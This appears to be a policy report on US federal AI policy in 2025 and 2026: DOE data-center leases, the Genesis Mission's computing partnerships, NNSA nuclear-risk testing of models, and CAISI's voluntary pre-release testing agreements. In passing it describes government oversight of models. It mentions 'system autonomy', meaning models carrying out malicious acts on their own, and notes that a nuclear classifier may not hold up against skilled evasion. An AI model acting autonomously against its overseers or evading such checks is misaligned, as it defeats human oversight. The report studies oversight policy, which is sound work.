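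The July order and the fact sheet do not criticize model testing, and neither does the Department of Energy's announcement of its four sites the next day. The Action Plan attacked the 2023 order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", but it also recommended that the government evaluate more models.

### Bundling or a rejection of conditions

The testing condition may have been removed because Biden had bundled it with terms that Trump was bound to oppose. Biden's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) listed AI safety among the order's aims, along with clean energy, low consumer prices, competition and national security. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warned in January 2025 that the order's goals would be hard to reconcile.

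The White House plan is the best evidence for this explanation, because it suggests that the administration did not oppose government testing. The Commerce Department had renamed AISI as CAISI in June, and the plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". These risks included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan argued that American models were ahead, so their dangers would show what foreign adversaries might soon be able to do. It also urged agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date.

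But bundling does not explain why the White House revoked the whole order. The same plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI, and otherwise left the guide in place. Trump could have edited Biden's order in the same way, or copied its one-sentence testing clause into his own.

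The other explanation is that the administration did not want such conditions on construction. The plan called for "removing all extraneous policy requirements" from federally subsidized semiconductor factories and criticized "sweeping ideological agendas". It backed model testing and data centers on federal land in separate chapters, without making one depend on the other.

The administration was still willing to set other conditions, however. The plan proposed barring federal agencies from contracting with developers of large language models unless their systems were free of ideological bias. It also proposed requiring research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The screening rule would be a safety condition on federal support, much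 like Biden's testing condition but with stricter enforcement.

Trump probably revoked the order because it bundled the testing clause with other provisions, and he probably did not restore the clause because he preferred fast construction and voluntary cooperation. The evidence for that preference is weaker because it comes mostly from what the July order left out.

The testing that the plan recommended could cover models trained anywhere, including on private land, which Biden's condition did not. But it dealt only with national-security risks, while Biden's clause also covered "other significant risks". It also relied on developers' consent, so a company that refused to let CAISI test its models would not lose a lease.

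## Department of Energy land leases since July 2025

The Department of Energy went ahead with its plan to lease land for AI data centers after Trump revoked the January 2025 order. In autumn 2025 it invited bids at four sites with a nuclear history. By the end of July 2026 it had announced projects at two of them and at a fifth site, in Ohio. Its request for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, includes long, strict terms on foreign ownership but does not require companies to let the government evaluate their models.

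### The sites and the chosen firms

| Site | Invitation | Land on offer | Bids due | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8, 2025 | About 44,000 acres for quick development | November 7, 2025 | Selection planned for December 19, 2025; result unclear |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas | December 1, 2025 | Department not taking up the proposals for now |
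| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | 3,103 acres in ten tracts, with 450 at most likely to go out on lease | January 9, 2026 (originally December 5) | Amentum negotiating a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | October 31, 2025 | About 785 acres | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield to develop and operate the campus |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Not one of the four sites | Not applicable | Not applicable | Project announced in March 2026 |

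Idaho came first and had by far the most land. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a law firm's account of a meeting for bidders, reports that the department offered developers there little else. They could not use the laboratory's internal power network or the federal government's water rights, and they had to arrange their own fiber connection. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) gave December 19 as the expected selection date. Coverage of the program in July 2026 named developers at other sites but none in Idaho.

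The landlord at Savannah River is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, for a planned 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and nuclear power later. The agency stressed in *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) that this was not a final lease award, and that any agreement still depended on negotiations, permits and "safety and security evaluations". That phrase appears in a list of approvals for the project, so it probably refers to the site and its power plant, not to AI models.

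Nine days later the department announced the Paducah partnership. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the data center campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the power supply, including 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. Tamborrino reported that the campus will draw up to 1.8 gigawatts, about 1.2 of them for computing, and will be completed in 2032. The department expected construction to finish in 2031. Biden's order had aimed for full capacity by the end of 2027.

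The department included the Portsmouth site in Ohio on its list of 16 possible sites in April 2025 but left it off the shortlist of four in July. Portsmouth nevertheless got a project before any of the shortlisted sites did. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the Portsmouth project as similar to the one at Paducah.

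Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge, but the department turned them down for the time being. A spokesman told Pounds in August 2026 that the department would concentrate on "completing and signing" leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason, and said it had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge.

His remark also shows that the Portsmouth and Paducah leases were unfinished in late August, although the department and its partners had said in July that they had "signed a partnership" for Paducah. The Savannah River and Paducah announcements did not include the text of a lease, so outsiders have to judge the program mostly by the terms in its invitations to bid.

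### What the department asked for at Oak Ridge

The most detailed public evidence on these leases is the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited proposals for Oak Ridge. It describes the deal as a real estate transaction, so the usual federal purchasing rules do not apply. A signed lease could differ from the request, since the department expected to negotiate the details with the winners.

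| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Federal standards, including protection of model weights | Present: a security plan from each bidder. No mention of model weights. |
| Physical security | Federal standards | Present: covered by the same plan, with fencing where the department wants it |
| Foreign ownership | Reports on investors, with limits on risky ones | Present: majority US ownership and reviews throughout the lease |
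| Tenants | No duty to pass the testing condition on to them | Present: no sublease without the department's approval |
| Government use of compute | Access to models for national-security work | Optional: bidders may offer computing to the department |
| Model evaluation | Memorandum with AISI | Absent |

The terms on foreign ownership were the strictest. A bidder had to be organized in the United States, with majority domestic ownership and control. The department would check it for foreign influence before choosing it and throughout the lease. If a company's disclosures went out of date, for example because a foreign investor bought a stake, it had 15 business days to correct them.

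An appendix lists stricter clauses that the department might add. They would require the leaseholder to give advance notice of new directors, debts to lenders in a "foreign country of concern", and any equipment from such a country that would connect to the internet. The department could exclude a company from the project or terminate the lease, and nobody could appeal its decision.

Biden's order included a lease term on investors, and Trump's July 2025 order had no equivalent. The department restored a version of that term on its own authority. It could have done the same with the testing condition, because neither the July order nor the leasing statute prohibited it.

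The security terms give the department similar powers of enforcement but specify much less. Each bidder had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department would refine the plan with the winner, review security throughout the lease, and terminate the lease if it found a serious risk that the company could not fix. But the request describes the plan only as "based on existing standards" and does not specify which ones. During negotiations, the department could have insisted on protection for model weights, but bidders had no notice that it would.

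Security also carried little weight in choosing a winner. The security plan was one of 17 elements in the "Project Plan", which was one of the two least important of the five selection factors. The bidder's finances and what the government would get in return for the land mattered most. The department did consider a bidder's willingness to meet security requirements under the organization and experience factor, which ranked in the middle.

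Officials could enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. That access would let them inspect a building, but not run a model on the servers inside or read the results of a company's own safety tests.

The department was more flexible about computing for its own use. Bidders could discuss providing computing to the department or its researchers, either as part of the rent, if the law allowed, or under a separate contract. The department also said in the request that Oak Ridge National Laboratory might need more computing from October 2028. But a project had to make financial sense without any government customer. The department did not ask for access to the models that private customers would train there.

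The department included no testing term, though it was willing to ask for a long and detailed lease. It presumed that a new building on the site of K-25, a demolished uranium plant that was a mile from end to end, would have to convey the scale of the old one. It also wanted a wildfire plan, a survey of plants and animals, and a bond to pay for demolition. Its optional ideas for bidders' workforce plans included online AI lessons for schoolchildren.

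Two general provisions could have left some room for testing. In one, the department reserved the right to add requirements that bring a lease into line with the law or its own policies. If the Secretary of Energy adopted a policy that tenants must work with CAISI, the department could use this provision to add that requirement to a lease it had not yet signed.

The request also bans uses of the land that endanger the health and safety of workers, the community or the government. An official might try to apply this ban to a dangerous AI model. That would stretch the ban's meaning, because it appears in a list of rules on site security and on conflicts with the department's operations. Without a right to test the model, the official might also be unable to show that it was dangerous.

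The department also circulated a draft lease for the tract next to the laboratory. *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the Oak Ridge files on the procurement website Sweetspot, mentions insurance, security rules and the government's right to end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changes. It does not mention model testing, but its one-paragraph description of the lease could easily have omitted such a term.

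### The terms at the other sites

Less is public about the terms at the sites where the department chose developers. At Savannah River, it wanted majority US ownership and a review of foreign influence, according to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*. Leases could run for up to 50 years, and the department expected the data centers to do mainly commercial AI work. It would not consider proposals without a plan for generating power.

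According to Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, Paducah's invitation also required a security plan and a national-security check on foreign connections. A leaseholder would need written consent before transferring its rights to a company under foreign influence. In judging bids, the department gave equal weight to the project's chances of success, the bidder's experience, its finances, and its plans for permits and siting.

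Neither digest lists an evaluation of AI models, but both are brief summaries of long files, so the omission is weaker evidence than the Oak Ridge text. In Idaho, the department let applicants propose computing for its own use, much as it did at Oak Ridge, but the Idaho terms on security and testing are unclear. The Portsmouth terms are even harder to assess because the department chose that site outside the four-site competition.

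Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compared all four invitations and found the same three types of project in each, along with the same preference for new energy technology, especially nuclear and geothermal. Its discussion of the lease terms covers construction, power, cleanup and permits. If any of the four had required model testing, a law firm advising possible bidders would probably have mentioned it.

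### Whether the 2025 clause would have reached the AI developers

Biden's testing clause required a data center's owner or operator, but not its tenants, to sign the memorandum with the testing institute. At Paducah, Brookfield would have had to sign, but NextEra would not, because it will own only the power supply. SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025) reproduces a notice stating that the leaseholder at Savannah River is to own and operate the data center, so Amentum would have had to sign there.

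Neither Brookfield nor Amentum develops frontier models. They will presumably rent their buildings or computing capacity to companies that do, but the July 2026 announcements named no AI tenants.

Suppose an AI developer rents half of the Paducah campus and trains a model there that turns out to be good at finding flaws in banking software. If CAISI asked for help evaluating the model, Brookfield could describe the building and perhaps how much electricity the tenant uses, but it probably could not give CAISI access to the model. Brookfield could still truthfully say it had cooperated as far as it could.

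Biden's clause would therefore have left out the most important companies at both sites if the department had copied it into the leases word for word. The problem would have been smaller if OpenAI or Google had leased the land directly. Google and Meta sent people to the Savannah River bidders' meeting in December 2025, so large AI companies had at least some interest in the program.

The department could have dealt with this through its control over subleases. At Oak Ridge it could refuse to approve a sublease for "any justifiable reason", so it could have asked whether a proposed tenant had agreed to testing. Bidders also had to explain who would use the data center, so officials would have known about the main customers early. But according to Sweetspot's digest, the department indicated in answers to bidders' questions that it would not restrict future tenants unless they were foreign.

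Sublease approval would also miss some customers. A company that takes over a building needs a sublease, but a company that rents servers by the hour is buying a service and probably doesn't need one. Many AI developers rent servers this way, and there may be a cloud company between them and the landlord.

A clause that the leaseholder must copy into its own contracts would work better. The Oak Ridge request already has one, which requires the leaseholder to include the substance of the anti-kickback rules in its subcontracts. That clause covers suppliers, not customers, so the department would need a new one for model testing. The new clause would allow the leaseholder to sell capacity for training frontier models only to developers that had a testing agreement with CAISI, and would require any cloud company reselling that capacity to apply the same rule. Small customers could be exempt.

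### Military land

The armed services lease spare land under a different statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, which normally limits a lease to five years and lets the government revoke it at any time. The secretary of the service can waive both terms for national defense or the public interest. Few lenders would finance a billion-dollar building on land that the government could take back at will, so a data center developer is likely to need these waivers, and a secretary could ask for model testing in return.

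The Air Force did not do so when it offered land at five bases in October 2025. The background checks described in its program guide determine who can enter a base but give the government no information about what a tenant's models can do.

### Construction speed and the government's leverage

Developers who want to build quickly have good reason to be wary of extra lease terms. Perkins Coie expected lease negotiations with the government to be complex and was unsure whether developers would find the terms commercially acceptable. Developers also face environmental and historic-preservation reviews, and connecting to the grid is often the biggest risk. A developer in Idaho has to find its own power and water anyway, so a few more conditions might persuade it to buy private land instead.

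The concern is more serious for a landlord such as Brookfield than for an AI company building for itself. Brookfield needs tenants, and probably needs some of them to commit before lenders will finance the buildings. An AI developer that dislikes government testing can rent elsewhere. Tenants would be particularly reluctant to promise to accept whatever tests the government wants over a lease of 20 or 30 years, because neither side knows what AI models or tests will look like by then.

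But the program has been slow even without any known testing term. At Oak Ridge, the department hoped to finish negotiating within 90 days of the deadline for bids. At Savannah River, it took 192 days just to choose a company to negotiate with, and at Paducah, the announcement came 180 days after the deadline. Construction there will take until 2031 or later. CAISI and a tenant could work out a testing agreement during those years without delaying any building, provided the lease set out the main duties from the start.

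A testing requirement would also be a small burden for some tenants. Several leading developers already have voluntary agreements that let CAISI test their models, and a lease could accept those agreements as sufficient. The requirement would mainly affect developers that had refused to take part or later wanted to stop.

The argument that the government is giving up bargaining power rests on timing. Before signing a lease, the department can choose among bidders or reject them all, as it did at Oak Ridge. After signing, it has a tenant for decades and can add requirements only if the lease allows it or the tenant agrees. Besides land, the department can offer loans through its loan office for up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible cost, although the Paducah partners are using private money.

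A safety condition on federal land leases would cover a small part of the industry, because the department has announced only three projects. The government would gain the most from such a condition if the federal sites became some of the largest training centers in the country. Their size makes this possible, but the landlords may rent them out mainly for running finished models.

On balance, the risk of delay is a good argument against a vague or open-ended testing term, but a weak one against a short clause that accepts existing agreements with CAISI. The department has already reserved the right to end a lease at Oak Ridge over a foreign investor. Savannah River was the clearest remaining opportunity in July 2026, because the government had chosen Amentum but not yet agreed on a lease.

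## Department of Energy computing partnerships with AI companies

The Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. Since October 2025, the department has announced new ones that it will share with companies that help pay for them. AI developers also supply the laboratories with models and engineers. Most of this work is now part of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The order that created the program calls for strict rules on security and vetting but does not require anyone to evaluate the models that partners bring or train. Another part of the department tests commercial models for nuclear risks.

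### What the Genesis Mission builds

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, through Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Under the order, the Secretary of Energy must set up an American Science and Security Platform. Its main parts are:

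- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing, with enough capacity to train large models;
- scientific datasets, both the government's own and private ones;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks;
- AI agents that explore possible designs and automate steps in research;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

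A materials scientist might have an agent propose a thousand alloys, simulate them on a supercomputer, and send the best ten to a robotic laboratory.

Federal agencies that join the mission must use the platform for research on listed national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Research fellows and interns can get access through placements at the laboratories. Companies and universities can collaborate once the department has vetted them.

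*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) described contributions from several agencies in July 2026, and more than a dozen had joined by October. By then the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Zhang reported that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to it.

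### What the order requires of partners

Section 5(c) of the order covers partnerships with outside organizations.

| Subject | What the Secretary of Energy must do |
|---|---|
| Security | Set uniform and stringent cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators who use the datasets, models or computers |
| User vetting | Establish procedures for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" |
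| Data | Control access, and require compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules |
| Intellectual property | Set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments |
| Evaluation of models | Nothing |

These are instructions to the Secretary, so a partner's duties depend on the rules and agreements the department writes. The order sets deadlines for building the platform but none for the partnership rules.

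Section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", concerns the program's performance. The Secretary must report every year on matters such as the platform's capabilities, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The required topics do not include the risks of the models, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Security and vetting would help keep a model away from thieves and foreign agents, but they would not reveal what the model can do. A trustworthy biologist with a secure account could still train a model that turns out to be useful for designing a pathogen, and the order would not require anyone to check for that.

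The department could add such a check without any change to the order. The order calls for standard partnership agreements, including agreements on sharing models, and the department could put a testing clause in them.

### The agreements with AI companies

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding. The signatories listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include five major model developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), as well as chip makers and cloud companies. Each signatory had either answered a request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories.

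The Genesis memorandums are about using companies' models, while the memorandum of understanding that Biden's testing condition called for was about finding dangers in them. OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in laboratory research, and Anthropic offered a dedicated engineering team to build agents and specialized skills for its Claude models, according to EnergyNow (2025).

The commitments seem loose. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a way to "explore opportunities" for further work. The terms were also negotiable. FedScoop reported that Radical AI, a New York company that had no active project with the department, negotiated with officials to fit the memorandum to its expertise. The department could therefore have proposed a testing clause only to the few companies that develop frontier models.

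The Genesis Mission Consortium gave the partners a permanent forum in February 2026. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to it, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

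This weakens the department's bargaining position. Biden's testing condition relied on companies wanting something from the government. In these partnerships the AI developers are mostly the ones giving, so the department would be asking them to accept testing as a condition of donating. They do get benefits such as experience with scientific users and a closer relationship with a large potential customer, but a developer that disliked the terms could refuse them without losing any computing power.

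The department attaches conditions to its own funding. Wilkinson reported that large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner, and companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards.

### The shared supercomputers

Chip makers get more from the department than model developers do. The department traditionally buys supercomputers through competitive bidding. In October 2025 it introduced a second approach, in which a company invests alongside the government and the two share the computing power. The department expected this to cut the time to set up a machine from years to months, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025).

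| System | Laboratory | Main companies | Arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Joint investment; half the time for Genesis, half for paying users | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Competitive purchase | Delivery planned for 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment and computing; no split announced | Delivery planned for 2026 |
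| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment and computing; no split announced | No delivery date announced |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | No sharing announced | Planned |

Lux was the first test of the new approach. Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected to deploy it in early 2026, but AMD later said it expected funded projects to start in October. In November Lux entered the Top500 list of supercomputers in 14th place, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. This was later than planned, but still only about a year after the announcement.

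Accounts of who paid for Lux differ. Tom's Hardware reported that the companies would pay for the hardware and software of both Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, while the laboratory hosted them. That cannot be entirely right for Discovery, which the department is buying in the usual way. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory at roughly the cost of providing it. He also noticed that references to Oracle, originally a partner in Lux, disappeared around early 2026. The department put the total public and private investment in the two machines at more than $1 billion but did not break it down.

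Argonne's Solstice system will have 100,000 NVIDIA chips, about 25 times as many as Lux, and its Equinox system will have 10,000. Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to existing computing. *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* says the laboratory expects scientists to train "new frontier models" on the two systems. It also describes the partnership as in accordance with the July 2025 order that revoked Biden's testing condition.

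Solstice would exceed the size above which the 2023 order required owners to report a computing cluster, so the terms for using it matter more than those for Lux. The Argonne announcement does not say how much computing time NVIDIA and Oracle will get, whether they can sell that time, or what rules their customers would have to follow.

At Los Alamos, the National Nuclear Security Administration plans two more machines with NVIDIA chips, according to NNSA (2026).

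### Buying time on Lux

The public terms for Lux are the most detailed. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) operates the machine for the department and has 3.5 million node-hours a year to allocate. A node-hour is an hour on one of the machine's roughly 500 computers, each with eight AI chips. Half the time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD uses some of the other half for development and testing, and makes some available to public or private partners who pay for it.

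A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months and can run a project for up to five years. The security controls are the same as on Frontier, the laboratory's flagship supercomputer, and allow export-controlled software and data. The terms contain nothing about evaluating the models that partners train.

The minimum purchase for a paying partner is 175,000 node-hours, which amounts to about 2.5 × 10^25 operations at Lux's theoretical top speed for AI training. That is a quarter of the 2023 order's main reporting threshold, and real training runs are slower, so they would complete fewer operations in the same node-hours. Lux is therefore an unlikely place to train a leading chatbot.

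Lux could perform 10^23 operations, the order's lower threshold for biological models, in about 700 node-hours at top speed. Even at a third of that speed, a partner would use just over 1 percent of the minimum purchase to reach the threshold. Since biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields, the scientific models on these machines may deserve testing more than the chatbots do.

Users of the department's computers already accept many other duties:

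- OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement* (2024) makes the lead researcher on an industry project certify compliance with export controls, submit quarterly progress reports and take part in an annual user survey.
- The center's general rules ban malicious software and require deletion of all data from a sensitive project within 30 days of its end, according to OLCF.
- NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement*, a 2016 contract for paying users at a department computing center in California, requires the user to agree on a "meaningful list" of results for public release.

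C3+3's *INL-HPC User Policy*, the rules for computers at Idaho National Laboratory, prohibits models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on any equipment that the Department of Energy owns, paid for or has connected to its networks. The ban depends on who made the model, so it requires no testing. But it shows that the department can restrict the models on its machines through ordinary user rules, without an executive order.

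Biden's testing condition would probably not have covered Lux, because OLCF operates the machine and its customers only buy time.

### How the department tests models for nuclear risk

The National Nuclear Security Administration also tests whether commercial AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Companies cannot easily do this themselves because much of the relevant information is classified, so most of their employees could not tell whether a model's answer about weapon design was correct. Publishing a test with an answer key would leak sensitive information.

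Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. His national security memorandum of October 2024 asked the department's National Nuclear Security Administration to develop fast, systematic testing for nuclear and radiological risks. The plan called for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, a way for experts to probe models, and secure ways to move companies' models into government facilities. In November 2024, ten of the department's national laboratories joined a model-testing task force led by the US AI Safety Institute (AISI).

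Anthropic has described its arrangement in the most detail. The agency has tested the company's Claude models since early 2024 under a voluntary partnership. Government specialists evaluate the models in a secure environment. To protect classified information, they give Anthropic only general metrics and advice. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models that it does not publish the results.

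In August 2025 Anthropic publicly outlined one product of this work, an AI classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic built it using a list of warning signs that the agency supplied. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the questions about weapons and none of the harmless ones. That is encouraging, but artificial prompts are a weak guide to how the classifier would do against a skilled person trying to get around it.

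In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o model could help people with practical biology tasks in the laboratory, such as growing cells.

This testing is hard to judge because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing how the models scored or whether a poor result ever delayed a release. The agency does have expertise that CAISI lacks, and its work led to at least one safeguard.

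### Whether computing depends on testing

Neither the Genesis order nor the public terms for Lux make access to computing depend on nuclear-risk testing, and the announcement of the December 2025 memorandums does not connect the two. Anthropic takes part in both Genesis and nuclear-risk testing, but nothing in these documents would end its role in Genesis if it withdrew its models from testing. The full memorandums could include a testing requirement, though it would be odd for the department to leave that out of its announcement.

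Part of the explanation may be organizational. Gil runs the Genesis Mission as under secretary for science, while the nuclear agency has its own head and considerable independence within the department. Both chains of command lead to the Secretary of Energy, who could connect the programs.

This would be easier in one respect than putting a testing condition in a land lease. At Paducah, the government would have to go through a private landlord to reach the developer's model, whereas a model on Lux is already on a computer that a national laboratory operates, and the customer has a direct agreement with the laboratory. Officials would still need the customer's permission to examine the model, since paying users expect their work to stay confidential, but officials could ask for that permission in the user agreement.

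The main argument against a general requirement is that nuclear specialists are scarce and should not spend their time on a model that predicts the weather. Most Genesis projects have nothing to do with weapons. A narrower rule could apply only to general-purpose models above a certain size and to models trained on biological or weapons-related data. The department would have the most leverage with companies that want large blocks of time on Solstice, and the least with developers that only lend their models to its scientists.

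The mission depends on the department's continued support, as would any rule in the user agreements. Gil told Axios that the mission would survive political change only if Congress spent more on research and passed a bipartisan law codifying the mission (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). A separate bill would give the department a mandatory testing program for advanced AI. If Congress took up both measures, it could make testing a condition of using the computers.

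## The government testing institute and its voluntary agreements

Biden signed three documents that assigned work to the Commerce Department's testing institute: the October 2023 order, a national security memorandum and the January 2025 order. Trump has rescinded all three. Yet in 2026 the institute had testing agreements with more companies than it had under Biden.

### From the founding to the first agreements

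The department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the 2023 order. The department created the institute to help with its own duties under the order, so revoking the order took away some of the institute's tasks but did not close it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says, less precisely, that the order established the institute.

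AISI's original job was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study new risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reported that Congress set aside $10 million in the 2024 budget to establish it.

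In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategy for the institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed problems the institute faced, including a lack of standard metrics for frontier models and immature testing methods. The institute had opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit staff. It also planned a research network with similar bodies in Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union.

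Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements on August 29, 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly and that both companies were under scrutiny from regulators. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

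### The October 2024 national security memorandum

Two months later, the institute got its most detailed instructions in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25. The memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact for companies willing to have their models tested.

AISI was to lead unclassified testing for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which covers models that carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The Department of Energy was responsible for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests of hacking ability. Where appropriate, AISI's tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and free expression.

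The memorandum also set deadlines. By April 22, 2025, AISI was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. It had to share any risks it found and possible fixes with the developer and the president's national security adviser. Other agencies that tested models had to send AISI their results within 30 days. By July 21, 2025, and every year after that, AISI was to report to the president on its findings, whether companies needed to fix anything, and whether the tests were good enough.

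These duties applied to officials. Companies could refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the advice they received, without breaking any rule.

### What changed with the new name

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The tasks listed after that were less of a break with the past than his complaint suggests.

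| Subject | AISI, 2023 to 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and research | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unclassified voluntary tests | Unclassified voluntary tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Standards and guidance | Safety, security and testing | Security of AI systems and voluntary industry standards | Narrowed |
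| Autonomous behavior of models | Named as a risk to test | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Tested where appropriate | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Authentication of AI-generated content | Standards planned | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a named task | Tests for hidden flaws and foreign influence, and studies of how widely people use them | Added |
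| Other countries | Research network with similar institutes | Opposition to burdensome foreign rules, and US dominance of international standards | Largely reversed |

The word "safety" appears in the department's statement only as part of the institute's old name. But the statement gives cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples, so CAISI could still test for autonomous behavior. NSM-25 also remained in force for another year, so the president's written instructions still included autonomy and civil rights, which were not on the department's list.

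CAISI acted on its new task of studying foreign models by publishing evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd cites both evaluations with approval. DeepSeek releases its model weights publicly, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test its models.

### How a voluntary agreement works

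The 2024 agreements gave AISI access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

By 2026 the institute had renegotiated both agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new versions reflect Lutnick's instructions and the July 2025 AI Action Plan. The announcement does not list the terms that changed. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

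Suppose one of these companies plans to release a model in eight weeks. Testing could go like this:

1. The company gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none. A normal chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testers who use only that version learn about its refusals and little about what it knows.
2. CAISI's staff test the model for national-security risks. Specialists from other agencies may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that the Energy Department's laboratories joined in 2024. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.
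3. CAISI gives the company its findings and may suggest changes, for instance if the model is too helpful to someone trying to grow a pathogen.
4. The company decides what to do. It can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release, or go ahead as planned. NIST refers to the results as "voluntary product improvements".

The agreements allow the institute to test models before release, and companies often remove the safeguards for these tests. Biden's lease clause guaranteed neither, but this access still depends on the company's goodwill. NIST has announced no minimum testing period, and the institute cannot block a release.

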